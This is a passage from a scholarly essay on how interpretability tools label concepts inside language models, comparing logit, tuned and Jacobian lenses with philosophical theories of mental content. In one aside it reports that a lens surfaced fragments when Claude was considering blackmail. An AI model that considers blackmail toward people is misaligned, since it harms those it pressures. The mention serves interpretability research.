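logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding, norm is the model's last rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the final layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change anything, but much less true earlier. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a prompt where Mars was an intermediate step towards Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer, "red". In the later layers, the logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red". In layers less than 58 per cent of the way through the model, it showed fragments such as "vah"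 and "valea".

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, also found the logit lens brittle. They trained a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix and a constant vector, to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final output. The resulting tuned lens predicts that output better than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

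However, good prediction can be a defect in a tool for finding out what a representation is. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant vector, which is the same whatever the activation contains. The labels it gives at those depths therefore depend mostly on the layer rather than the activation.

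Nanda explains the problem by contrasting a trained predictor with a derivative. The predictor estimates what the model will probably be representing at the end, given that it is now representing basketball, so its output includes everything that usually goes with basketball. The derivative measures the effect of the representation itself: what the model would become more likely to say if it represented basketball very slightly more.

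### Deriving the J-lens vector

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues answers the second question. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The final stream at the same or a later position t′ changes by approximately Kδ, where K is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives

K = ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Gurnee and colleagues average K over starting positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix J for each layer. Putting it in front of the unembedding gives the lens:

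J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, so that later layers change nothing.

Each token w has a row r_w in the unembedding. Leaving the final rescaling aside, the average effect of δ on the token's logit is

r_w · (Jδ) = (Jᵀ r_w) · δ.

The vector j_w = Jᵀ r_w is the J-lens vector for w. Among all small changes of a given length, a change along j_w raises w's logit the most, because a dot product is largest when its two vectors point in the same direction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which uses these vectors to compare models, shows that this remains exactly true of the average over contexts, because averaging is linear. The rescaling doesn't change the ranking of tokens, because its fixed part can be included in r_w and its variable part divides every token's score by the same number.

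In the four-coordinate model, the layer adds x4 to x1 and x2 to x3, so the J-lens vector for "Paris" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the one for "French" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Scoring each direction by its dot product with these vectors gives u a 1 for "Paris" and v a 1 for both words. The direction q, which the logit lens missed, scores 1 for "Paris", and u − q, which the logit lens labeled "Paris", scores 0. These scores exactly equal the total effects.

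A J-lens label summarizes a direction's causal effects, so a label theorist who adopts the J-lens accepts that what a direction does through later layers determines its label. On the full J-lens reading, u and v no longer clearly share a label, since v promotes "French" as strongly as "Paris". The two views still differ in how much of the causal role they include, because the J-lens covers only the average effect of small changes on the output.

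### J-space

A model has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so any activation can be written as a combination of J-lens vectors, usually in many different ways. To pick out the activations that have verbal content, Gurnee and colleagues allow only combinations of a few vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. J-space is the set of points these combinations can reach. With a limit of two, for instance, 0.8 of "Paris" plus 0.3 of "river" would be in J-space, while "Paris" minus "river" would normally not be. Geometrically, J-space is a large collection of cones that meet at the origin, one for each choice of vectors.

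The nearest point of J-space to an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations. A strict label theorist would have to say either that the rest contains no concepts or that it contains concepts whose words the lens cannot find. The first answer is hard to accept if later layers use the rest of the activation, and the second makes the label depend on a better instrument that nobody has built yet.

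The J-lens also works better in some layers and models than in others. Barez and colleagues report that its readings in Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, get clearer readings from earlier layers by changing how the derivatives pass back through the model. Nanda replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but a LessWrong post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on that much older and smaller model. Refitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. The poor result may partly reflect the post's use of the correct answer's rank as a measure, since the J-lens also predicts final outputs poorly in Sonnet 4.5. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every language model has labels that this method can read.

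### Why the average covers many contexts

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts, rather than computing it only on the prompt they want to understand, because a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with its particular use of the concept at that moment. For example, if one prompt asks which country Paris is in and another asks which river runs through it, a small push along a Paris direction might mainly make "France" more likely on the first and "Seine" more likely on the second. Averaging over a thousand varied prompts shrinks these specific effects and leaves the tendency, common to many contexts, to say "Paris" when the word fits.

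The model may not have occasion to say the word until much later. Nanda explains that after the words "Michael Jordan", a model looks up that Jordan played basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens limited to the current position would tend to miss this. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, and Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's advantage to its inclusion of later positions.

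The J-lens doesn't need a thousand prompts. With as few as ten, it recovered unspoken intermediate words in Sonnet 4.5 better than the logit and tuned lenses. But the purpose of averaging matters for the dispute about identity, because the average is designed to play down the effects on "France" and "Seine". A role theorist would cite those effects to show that the model has the concept of Paris and not merely a tendency to say the word.

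### What the average discards

Averaging most directly loses effects that cancel across prompts. Suppose the layer in the four-coordinate model instead adds x4 to x1 on half of all prompts and subtracts it on the other half. The single-prompt vectors for "Paris" are then (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), and their average is (1, 0, 0, 0). The direction q now has no label, although adding it changes the score of "Paris" on every prompt. The directions u and u + q have the same label at the same strength, but adding u always raises the score by 1, while adding u + q raises it by 2 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest.

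Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out in general which directions survive. For a direction d of length 1, they split the size of its averaged effect into three factors:

‖J d‖ = a(d) × ρ_τ(d) × ρ_c(d)

The magnitude a is the average size of the effect, whatever its direction. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is the fraction of a that remains after averaging the effect over later positions within each context. Context coherence, ρ_c, is the fraction of that averaged size that remains after also averaging over contexts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1.

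Here is a small example in which the effect is a single number.

| | One token later | Two tokens later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Prompt B | +1 | −3 | −1 |

The four effects have an average size of 2, so a = 2. Averaging along each row gives +2 and −1. The mean of their sizes is 1.5, so ρ_τ = 1.5/2 = 0.75. The mean of the signed values is 0.5, so ρ_c = 0.5/1.5, or one third. The product a × ρ_τ × ρ_c is 0.5, a quarter of the average effect size. Someone who saw only the 0.5 could not tell whether the direction had a weak, steady effect or a strong one that depends on the prompt.

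The J-lens therefore favours content that lasts over many tokens and has the same effect across contexts. The topic of a document is a better candidate than the part of speech of the current word, which changes from word to word. A direction whose effect reverses after an instruction such as "today is opposite day" would also lose strength. So a weak label may reflect how steady a representation's effects are more than how much the model uses it.

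Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers that learned to track three hidden variables in artificial sequences. They varied how long each variable lasted, how fast it rotated through its values, or how consistently the tokens revealed it. The leading directions of the J-lens generally picked out the variables in the predicted order, though the results for consistency across contexts were noisier. The models were very small and the task was easy. The formula also averages from the next token onwards, whereas Gurnee and colleagues include the current position. The three-way split is arithmetic, so it holds for any model, but nobody has yet measured how much large models lose to each factor.

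The current position matters a good deal. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each position in Qwen3-8B affects each later one. A small share of position pairs accounted for most of the effect and therefore dominated the average. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others.

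When Yan and colleagues built the lens from only the strongest 20 per cent of pairs, the number of places where it showed a known intermediate concept rose from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks. With the strongest 1 per cent, it fell to 16.5. There was no improvement on the multi-step reasoning task. Leaving out each position's effect on itself reduced the average to 15.0, so the pairs that prepare the next word also help to reveal intermediate concepts. Each of these choices produces somewhat different labels for the same activations, and no fact about the model determines which set of labels is the real one.

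According to Yan and colleagues, the average Jacobian would equal the best linear prediction of the later states if activations were Gaussian and fully determined those states. That would weaken Nanda's contrast between derivatives and prediction, but real activations are far from Gaussian, and the final state also depends on other positions. A prediction from one activation can therefore include effects of the surrounding text, while a derivative holds that text fixed. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations both shrink towards the last layer, which may be why early readings are so noisy.

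One response is to replace the single average with several. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes an average Jacobian for each, in what it calls the J++-lens. This keeps differences between clusters that a single average would blur. But if we took each cluster's reading as a label, one direction could have eight labels. With enough clusters, the labels would come close to listing what the direction does in each kind of context, which is a description of its causal role.

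### "Black" and "black hole"

Another objection is that, even with a perfect average, the J-lens has only one vector per token, and many concepts are not single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and that when Claude was considering blackmail the lens showed "black" and "ext", perhaps the start of "extortion". Someone reading the list has to put the pieces together. Adding the vectors for the pieces doesn't help, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same sum.

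Which concepts this view handles badly depends partly on how a model happens to divide text. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) compiled 2,400 test items for *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. In this set, 81 per cent of the hidden concepts are two tokens long for Gemma 3 and about 72 per cent are for Llama 3.1, and the rest are longer. If concepts were tokens, two models could differ in their concepts merely because their tokenizers split a word differently.

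Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally complete. They averaged the activations at the end of those passages and found the direction that best separates them from the activations for other words. The lens can find "blackmail" as a whole word, but it only covers words on the list, and like the tuned lens it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

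Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens needs no fixed list. It first uses the J-lens to find likely opening tokens, such as "black". It then gives the model the original prompt with each opening token and lets it complete the phrase, which produces candidates such as "black hole" and "black coffee".

Next it makes a vector for each candidate. The model reads a short text that asks it to remember the phrase and then continues with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." While the model reads that sentence, its activations still carry traces of the phrase. Gong and colleagues subtract the usual activation at each position and take a weighted average of what is left:

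v_C = Σ α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t)

Here h_t(C) is the activation at position t after the model has read phrase C, μ_t is the background for that position, and the weights α_t sum to 1. If the activation under study comes from another layer, they look for a vector in that layer whose effect, as estimated by the J-lens, matches that of v_C. They then compare this effect with the J-lens reading of the activation and rank phrases and single tokens on one scale.

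Gong and colleagues tested the vectors on phrases whose correct answer they already knew. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, as in "air" and "port". They then made a vector from each pair of pieces and checked which of the 500 ordinary J-lens vectors it most resembled. The right word came first in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Using only the first piece, or the average of the two, put the right word first in at most 66.8 per cent of cases.

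This is strong evidence that the vector reflects the whole word, but weaker evidence about phrases. The models represent "airport" as a unit, and Gong and colleagues had set the weights α_t so that vectors for 300 other single-token words would agree with the J-lens. Coming first among 500 also doesn't require a close match, only a closer one than the other 499. "Black hole" has no J-lens vector, so the same test cannot be used to check whether its vector is right.

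The second test used prompts that require an unstated concept. In one, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is the event horizon, but the model should first represent a black hole. The J-lens ranked "black" eighth on this prompt, and Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first. The table gives the percentage of the 2,400 prompts on which each method ranked the intended concept in its top ten in at least one middle layer.

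| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 |

Most failures occurred because the first stage did not include the right phrase among its candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the phrase by hand, the J-lens version ranked it in the top ten on 80 to 99 per cent of prompts. The template lens's rate also rose, to between 68 and 81 per cent. Much of its disadvantage in the table therefore comes from its list, which contained only about a quarter of the concepts.

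The proposing stage can get many phrases right by guessing from the prompt instead of reading the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9 per cent of the time. The scoring stage guards against this. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and swapped in an activation from a paired prompt, the ranking moved towards the other prompt's concept. It is still unclear how often a model forms the intended concept. When they reworded a subset of the prompts in three ways, the J-lens version succeeded on 43 to 56 per cent for Gemma, but on no more than about 4 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

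### Is the vector for a phrase still a label?

No output score exists for "black hole", so a representation cannot promote it as it would a single token. The nearest equivalent is the probability of producing both tokens in turn:

log P("black hole") = log P("black") + log P("hole" given "black")

The second term depends on what the model does once "black" is in the text. Gurnee and colleagues point out that differentiating it requires first generating the earlier tokens. The template lens avoids this by using contexts in which the model is about to say the word, so its vectors are at least similar to labels. Concept Lens instead uses what remains in the model after it has *read* the phrase, which is closer to an input description than to a label.

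This is less worrying for single words, because in the split-word test the traces of reading "airport" resemble the direction that disposes the model to say "airport" more than they resemble the directions for other words. For phrases, the best evidence comes from interventions. Gong and colleagues removed one concept's vector from an activation and added another's, which should make the model answer a prompt about the first concept as if it were about the second. With the J-lens version, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it in 16 per cent of trials for Qwen3.6-27B and 59 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. Adding random directions of the same size did this in fewer than 2 per cent. The vectors clearly affect what the models go on to compute, and this causal role is the evidence that they are good candidates for concepts.

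The label view also loses some of its original appeal when the labels are phrases. Tokens come from a finite vocabulary and any two are either the same or different, but the number of possible phrases is unlimited, and two phrases with different wording may label the same concept. For example, one reading that Gong and colleagues report is "contradiction between the statements", which could as easily have been "inconsistent claims". A label theorist needs a standard of sameness beyond the wording to decide whether those two phrases label one concept or two.

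## Views that use both standards or add a third

One standard beyond wording is reference, meaning what a phrase picks out in the world. "Contradiction between the statements" and "inconsistent claims" could label one concept because they describe the same situation. But reference alone misses some differences in meaning. As Fodor and Lepore explain in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, yet someone can deny that the Morning Star is the Evening Star without contradicting themselves.

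### Content with two parts

Two-factor theories say that content has an internal part, the conceptual role, and an external part, which ties the representation to things in the world. Either can vary while the other stays fixed. In Block's 1997 survey, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same external part but different internal parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described the opposite case. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different chemical takes the place of water. A person here and their double there use "water" the same way in all their reasoning, but they refer to different liquids.

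The best argument for keeping both parts is that they explain different things. Block imagines that he and his double are beside a swimming pool with their trousers on fire. Both believe that water puts out fires, and both jump in. Their shared internal states explain why they jump, but whether each belief is true depends on which liquid "water" refers to for the person who holds it.

This division carries over only partly to language models. Causal role can serve as the internal part, since it covers what the model will do with a representation, but the label that is supposed to show what the representation is about is also a fact about the model's internals. Suppose engineers on both planets train a model on the same strings of text and end up with the same weights. Every direction then has the same role and the same label in both models, including the one labelled "water", although the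 people who wrote the two sets of text were writing about different liquids. We can use the label to identify the referent only if we add facts about how people use the word.

If "Paris" names the city in both cases, u and v have the same referential part but different inferential parts. A two-factor theorist can say that this leaves no further question about whether u and v are the same.

That answer is less satisfying when the parts conflict. Fodor and Lepore ask what keeps a sentence's inferential role matched to its truth conditions. Why couldn't a sentence have the inferential role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block replies that anyone who accepts that sentences have both faces this question, whether or not they call both of them meaning. This is a fair reply to a rival philosopher, but it gives little help to a researcher who finds a direction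 that promotes "Paris" but that later layers process as they process representations of London. The researcher wants to know whether the model has made a mistake about Paris or about London, and the theory has no rule for deciding which part takes precedence.

Harman avoids the problem by using only one factor, a role that extends beyond the head to the objects a person sees and handles. For a model that only reads and writes text, such a role would presumably have to reach objects through the people who wrote its training data and those who act on its output.

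The internal part also has a problem of its own, because the meaning of a phrase should follow from the meanings of its words, but the phrase's role may not follow from their roles. Fodor and Lepore point out that a person may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" without inferring it from "brown" or from "cow". Block suggests either leaving such inferences out of meaning or letting the role of "brown" include what it does alongside "cow". The second option suits transformers quite well, since attention makes a word's effects depend on its neighbours.

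### What a state tracks, and why training kept it

Informational theories start from a representation's causes. In the simplest version, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Yetman notes that mutual information is symmetric, so if smoke carries information about fire, fire carries just as much about smoke. Information alone therefore can't explain why one thing represents the other.

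Like the role view, this view has trouble explaining error. If dogs usually activate a state but a blow to the head occasionally does too, the state carries information about "dog or blow to the head", so it would be accurate on both occasions and could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this the disjunction problem and traces Fodor's reply, asymmetric dependency, to 1987. On Fodor's account, the blow activates the state only because dogs do. Breaking the link between dogs and the state would also break the link between blows and the state, but not vice versa.

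The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows what tracking can and cannot establish about a feature's content. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, researchers checked that the feature responds to varied mentions of the bridge and that it activates most strongly only when the bridge is present. The second check matters because a feature for famous landmarks would pass the first. But the feature may also respond weakly to similar bridges, and we cannot determine from the activations alone whether those responses are errors or part of what it represents.

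Teleological theories use functions to explain how a representation can be wrong. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump because natural selection kept hearts for pumping. Similarly, a state represents the Golden Gate Bridge if some process of selection kept it for tracking that bridge, and it is an error for the state to activate for another bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators* reports an argument by Mollo and Millière that training a language model is the right kind of selection.

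A teleological theory applies to a particular direction only if training gave that direction a specific history. The training text must contain passages in which the presence of Paris, for example, affects the words that follow. The weights that write the direction must have taken or kept their values because doing so reduced prediction errors on those passages. This requires later layers to use the direction, since otherwise changing it would never have changed the error, and training could not have kept it for what it tracked. So both the causes and the effects of a direction matter on a teleological theory.

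Finally, Paris itself must have made the difference, not something that always accompanies it. If every passage about Paris also concerned France, the training history would be consistent with the direction representing either one. Intervening on the finished model can't reveal which history it had, because two models could have reached identical weights by different routes. Researchers with saved copies from throughout training could ablate the direction in each copy and see on which passages errors increase, which would at least rule out some histories.

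The theory can count representations with the same effects as different concepts. Adding u or q raises the score of "Paris" equally, but they are two concepts if training kept u because it tracked mentions of Paris and q because it tracked mentions of the Eiffel Tower. The theory can also count u and v as one concept, if training kept both because they tracked the city. The plural feature contributes to Pythia's error after "The lawyers that the minister". If training selected that feature for recording the number of the main subject, the feature would be right and later layers would be misusing it.

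The main difficulty is that training rewards a model for predicting words. A defender can say that the direction helped prediction by tracking the city, but a critic can answer that it helped by tracking the word "Paris", or by making that word more likely. If it helped by making the word more likely, the theory ends up relying on labels again.

### Concepts defined by pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to connect labels and effects mathematically. They defined a concept by word pairs, such as "king" and "queen" for male and female, and derived one vector for measuring the concept and another for changing it.

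The derivation concerns the final layer, where the model has turned its input into a vector λ and the unembedding gives each word y a vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). When we compare two words, the normalising constant cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the word vectors for "queen" and "king" is already a probe for male versus female, at least when the next word is one of these two. If the difference between the vectors for the French words "reine" and "roi" points the same way, one direction measures the concept in both languages.

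Steering requires a different vector, as a vocabulary of four words illustrates.

| Word | γ | Change in score after adding (1, 0) to λ | Change in score after adding (1, −1) to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

The measuring vector for male versus female is (1, 0), because queen minus king and reine minus roi both equal (1, 0). Adding it to λ favours the female words, but it also favours French, because it raises "roi" relative to "king". Adding (1, −1) favours the female word by the same amount in each language and doesn't affect the choice between languages.

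Park and colleagues prove the general version. The vector that changes a concept has a positive dot product with that concept's measuring vector and a zero dot product with the measuring vector of every "causally separable" concept, meaning one that can vary freely of it. They define a causal inner product as one that makes all such concepts perpendicular. It turns each measuring vector into the matching steering vector, and they estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors:

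steering vector = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × measuring vector

In the example, this gives (4, −4), which is (1, −1) at four times the length.

The result requires two-valued concepts with single-token examples, and it also depends on two strong assumptions. There must be enough separable concepts to span the whole space, and they must be uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Even then, the theory leaves one free parameter per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for choosing that value.

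They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For every concept except thing versus part, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. Adding the male-to-female steering vector after "Long live the" moved "queen" to the top of the predictions and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product.

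Later work weakened that last piece of evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that the covariance adjustment made nearly everything look perpendicular, including joy and sadness, categories of unrelated words such as "toaster" and "penguin", and concepts in an untrained unembedding. Two random directions in this LLaMA-2 model's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. The paper also notes that "king" and "queen" differ as playing cards, so one pair of words need not identify one concept. These objections don't undermine the steering results or explain why related concepts in LLaMA-2, such as those about verbs, were less perpendicular than unrelated ones.

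Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the adjustment helps to carry concept vectors from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it beat a plain rotation 50.3 per cent of the time. A control version with the same spread of variances but random directions beat the rotation 51.0 per cent of the time. The result suggests that the adjustment's directions are no better than random ones for this task, though the 2023 paper had not claimed they would be.

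Acharya and colleagues also found that differences between word vectors lie mostly where the unembedding varies a lot, whereas concept directions taken from activations lie mostly where it varies little. The formula above roughly predicts this, because dividing by the covariance shrinks the high-variance part of a vector and enlarges the rest. More favourably, *When Language Representations Interact* reports that 28 contrasts between languages were largely separable under the adjusted inner product in three multilingual models. The evidence for the inner product is mixed, and near-perpendicular concepts are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023.

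Park's group has since revised the theory. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, concede that many concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural word pairs, and they extend the definition to sets of words. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that probabilities can change even when differences between scores are held fixed. Suppose we add "friend" to the four words, with the vector (0, 0), and all five start out equally likely. A push along (1, −1) that triples the odds of "queen" over "king" cuts the probability of "friend", which has nothing to do with the contrast, from 20 to 11 per cent.

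The new method, dual steering, takes small steps and recalculates the covariance at each one, weighting words by their current probability. The 2023 formula matches its first step only when every word is equally likely. In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image-text model, dual steering changed unrelated outputs less than adding the probe vector did. So no single inner product captures the relation between the vector that measures a concept and the vector that changes it, because that relation depends on the context.

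The theory covers only the final layer, so it is of little help when label and role diverge inside the model. Only the unembedding follows that layer, so direct and total effects are equal there. In the four-coordinate model, v has become (1, 1, 1, 0) by that point and promotes "French" as well as "Paris". Under the theory, v would be a mixture if "French" counts as off-target, but we can't use the theory to determine whether u and v were one concept before the layer acted.

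### A standard chosen for the purpose

Another view is that there is no single right standard. Block allowed in 1986 that different theories of meaning may answer different, equally legitimate questions. On the purpose-relative view, the question of whether two representations are the same concept has no answer until someone specifies the purpose of asking it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a related movement, pragmatic interpretability, whose supporters judge methods by measurable progress on a task rather than by whether they explain the model. Joshi and colleagues want to add a causal account of when such success should generalise. They ask researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they have in mind, and the hypotheses they can't distinguish with their evidence.

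The best argument for this view is that what we can distinguish depends on what we can do. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and we need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, we can fix a set of tests and call two representations equivalent if every test gives the same result for both. Exact equivalence is transitive, so it sorts representations into groups that we can count. Adding a test can split a group but can't merge two groups.

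Directions u and v count as the same concept when read through the unembedding, while u and q count as the same when compared by total effects. The first grouping works for listing the words that a direction promotes directly, but someone who wants to suppress "Paris" without affecting "French" needs to distinguish u from v. A careful researcher would say that adding v at this layer raises "Paris" and "French" equally on a stated range of prompts, rather than that v is the concept of Paris.

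Joshi and colleagues limit claims about refusal in the same way. Changing how often a model refuses requests with an intervention supports a claim about the conditions tested, but it doesn't establish that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards.

Stating the contexts in which a representation was tested makes a claim about it more accurate, but people usually want to use the representation outside those contexts. Joshi and colleagues answer that we can sometimes prove which concepts a method will recover if we know how its data varies. For example, one type of autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. It can recover sentiment separately from topic if sentiment sometimes changes without topic, but not if the two always change together, however much data it has.

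The harder objection is that some purposes seem to require an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Someone who asks whether a model represents its own statement as false wants to know about the model, and it would be odd if the answer changed with the asker's project. A defender can reply that the question is too vague until the asker specifies which behaviour the representation should explain and on which prompts. The answer is then a fact about the model, though someone who specifies those details differently may get a different answer.

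## Same word in two uses, same use under two words: comparisons within one model

Python programmers use the word "for" in two main ways. In "for x in items: print(x)" it opens a loop, which repeats an instruction. In "[2 * x for x in items]" it belongs to a comprehension, which builds a whole list in one expression. Conversely, a code model's tokenizer may treat an indented "for" and a "for" at the left margin as unrelated tokens, although both open loops. A model's units follow the use if it has separate sets for loops and comprehensions, and the word if one set serves both.

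### From prompts to carriers

Wilam made both comparisons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code model. Its 24 layers contain 147,456 MLP neurons, and Wilam recorded each neuron's activation just before the MLP writes its result to the residual stream.

How strongly a neuron responds to loops depends on which loops are in the prompts. Wilam generates its prompts with a program, because hand-written templates fix details that may matter and passages from real programs leave everything uncontrolled. The program starts with eight basic loop shapes, such as one that runs over a range of numbers and keeps a count, and puts each into ninety surroundings that vary the vocabulary, the nesting and the amount of earlier code. Variable names and neighbouring statements appear at roughly the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. This gives 720 prompts for each construct, Wilam's term for a piece of Python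 grammar or a built-in name. The program then generates a second set with the same eight shapes and new surroundings, to show how much a measurement changes by chance.

Those 720 prompts form set A, in which the token has the use under study, such as "for" opening a loop. Set B has the same number of prompts with the token doing something else, for example inside a string, a comment or a longer name. A third set, of ordinary code, supplies the unit of measurement. If μ and σ are a neuron's average and spread on ordinary code at the same kind of position, Wilam converts each activation x, taken at the token "for", into

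z = (x − μ) / σ

and then computes

profile entry = (average z over set A) − (average z over set B).

Averaging removes what is specific to individual prompts, and the subtraction removes the token's own contribution. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's response to loops exceeds its response to the bare token by twice its usual spread.

The carriers of a construct are the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest entries, or 7,373 neurons. Wilam compares two constructs by the fraction of carriers they share, which would be 0.05 for two random sets. A construct compared with itself scores below 1 because the repeated draw picks out slightly different neurons. For the loop, the two draws share 0.872 of their carriers, which is the ceiling for any comparison with it.

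### A quarter and a half

At the end of training, the loop and the comprehension share between 0.250 and 0.266 of their carriers. The "if" statement and the "if" inside an expression share 0.266. Loops written with the two different tokens share 0.494, against a ceiling of about 0.84, which is lower because each set comes from fewer prompts. The two tokens' starting embeddings have a cosine similarity of only 0.056, so the overlap doesn't come from similar starting vectors. Wilam concludes that the model's "for" follows neither the token nor the use.

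A linear probe distinguished two uses of the same token with a median accuracy of 0.999, so the model clearly encodes the difference. But accuracy that high can't show how much the two uses have in common, which is the reason for counting carriers.

Both overlaps look more impressive than they are when compared with the chance level of 0.05. In *Representational drift in a code model*, a companion study of the same model, Wilam (2026) found that the median pair of constructs shares 0.130 of its carriers. From that baseline, the overlap between the loop and the comprehension is 16 to 18 per cent of the way to the ceiling, and the overlap between the loops under two tokens is about halfway. The baseline may not suit keywords, however, because 143 of the 169 constructs are built-in names, such as functions and types of error, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs involve no keyword. Two unrelated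 keywords might typically share more or less than 0.130.

Sharing between the carriers of the two loop tokens also rose during training, from 0.44 of its ceiling at the first checkpoint to 0.59 at the last. It rose for all twelve constructs whose keyword changes token when indented, but fell for about 80 per cent of all pairs of constructs. This is Wilam's best evidence that use comes to matter more than spelling as training proceeds.

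However, an indented loop usually sits inside a function, after different code, and in this comparison the token and the indentation always change together. Some of the missing half may therefore come from the loop's position. Repeating the comparison with a construct whose token stays the same when indented would show how much of it does.

### Do the carriers do anything?

To test whether the carriers affect the model's predictions, Wilam set their activations to zero and measured the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. The test covered 16 constructs with positions where the grammar determines what comes next, such as the colon at the end of a loop's first line. At the end of training, removing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing the same number of random neurons. That is like multiplying the probability of the correct token by about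 two thirds. The increase was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but larger than for every one of 320 random sets for only eight. The carriers of "try" had the largest effect, at 5.95 nats.

The carriers clearly have effects, but this check removes each whole set and measures the damage only to that set's own construct, so it doesn't show whether the quarter of carriers that loops and comprehensions share does the same thing in both. A role theorist would want to remove the loop's carriers and measure the damage to comprehensions, or to patch activations from a loop into a comprehension.

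Wilam chooses the carriers by what activates them, so the overlaps reflect grammatical use more directly than causal role. Two uses could activate entirely separate neurons that write the same vector to the residual stream, and the rest of the model would then process both uses in the same way. The word "for" is what the model has just read, not a label in the sense of a word that a representation promotes. In both loops and comprehensions, a variable name usually follows it. A label theorist could therefore accept all of Wilam's figures and still hold that the two uses involve one concept, if their carriers turned out to promote the same words. The figures mainly count against naming a set of neurons after the token that activates it.

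The companion study gives another reason not to equate a concept with its carriers. Wilam followed the carriers from about 4 billion training tokens to 2 trillion. After the first 84 billion, the loss at most of the positions fixed by grammar had stopped falling, but the carriers kept changing to the end. By then, only 14 per cent of the carriers from the 84-billion mark still belonged to their construct's set, and removing the old carriers did no clearly greater damage than removing a random set. A construct can thus share fewer carriers with its earlier self than a loop and a comprehension share at the same point in training. If concepts are individuated by neurons, the model kept replacing its concepts of Python grammar while using them equally well. On the role view, the concepts can stay the same because different neurons can take over the same role.

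### What the subtraction guarantees

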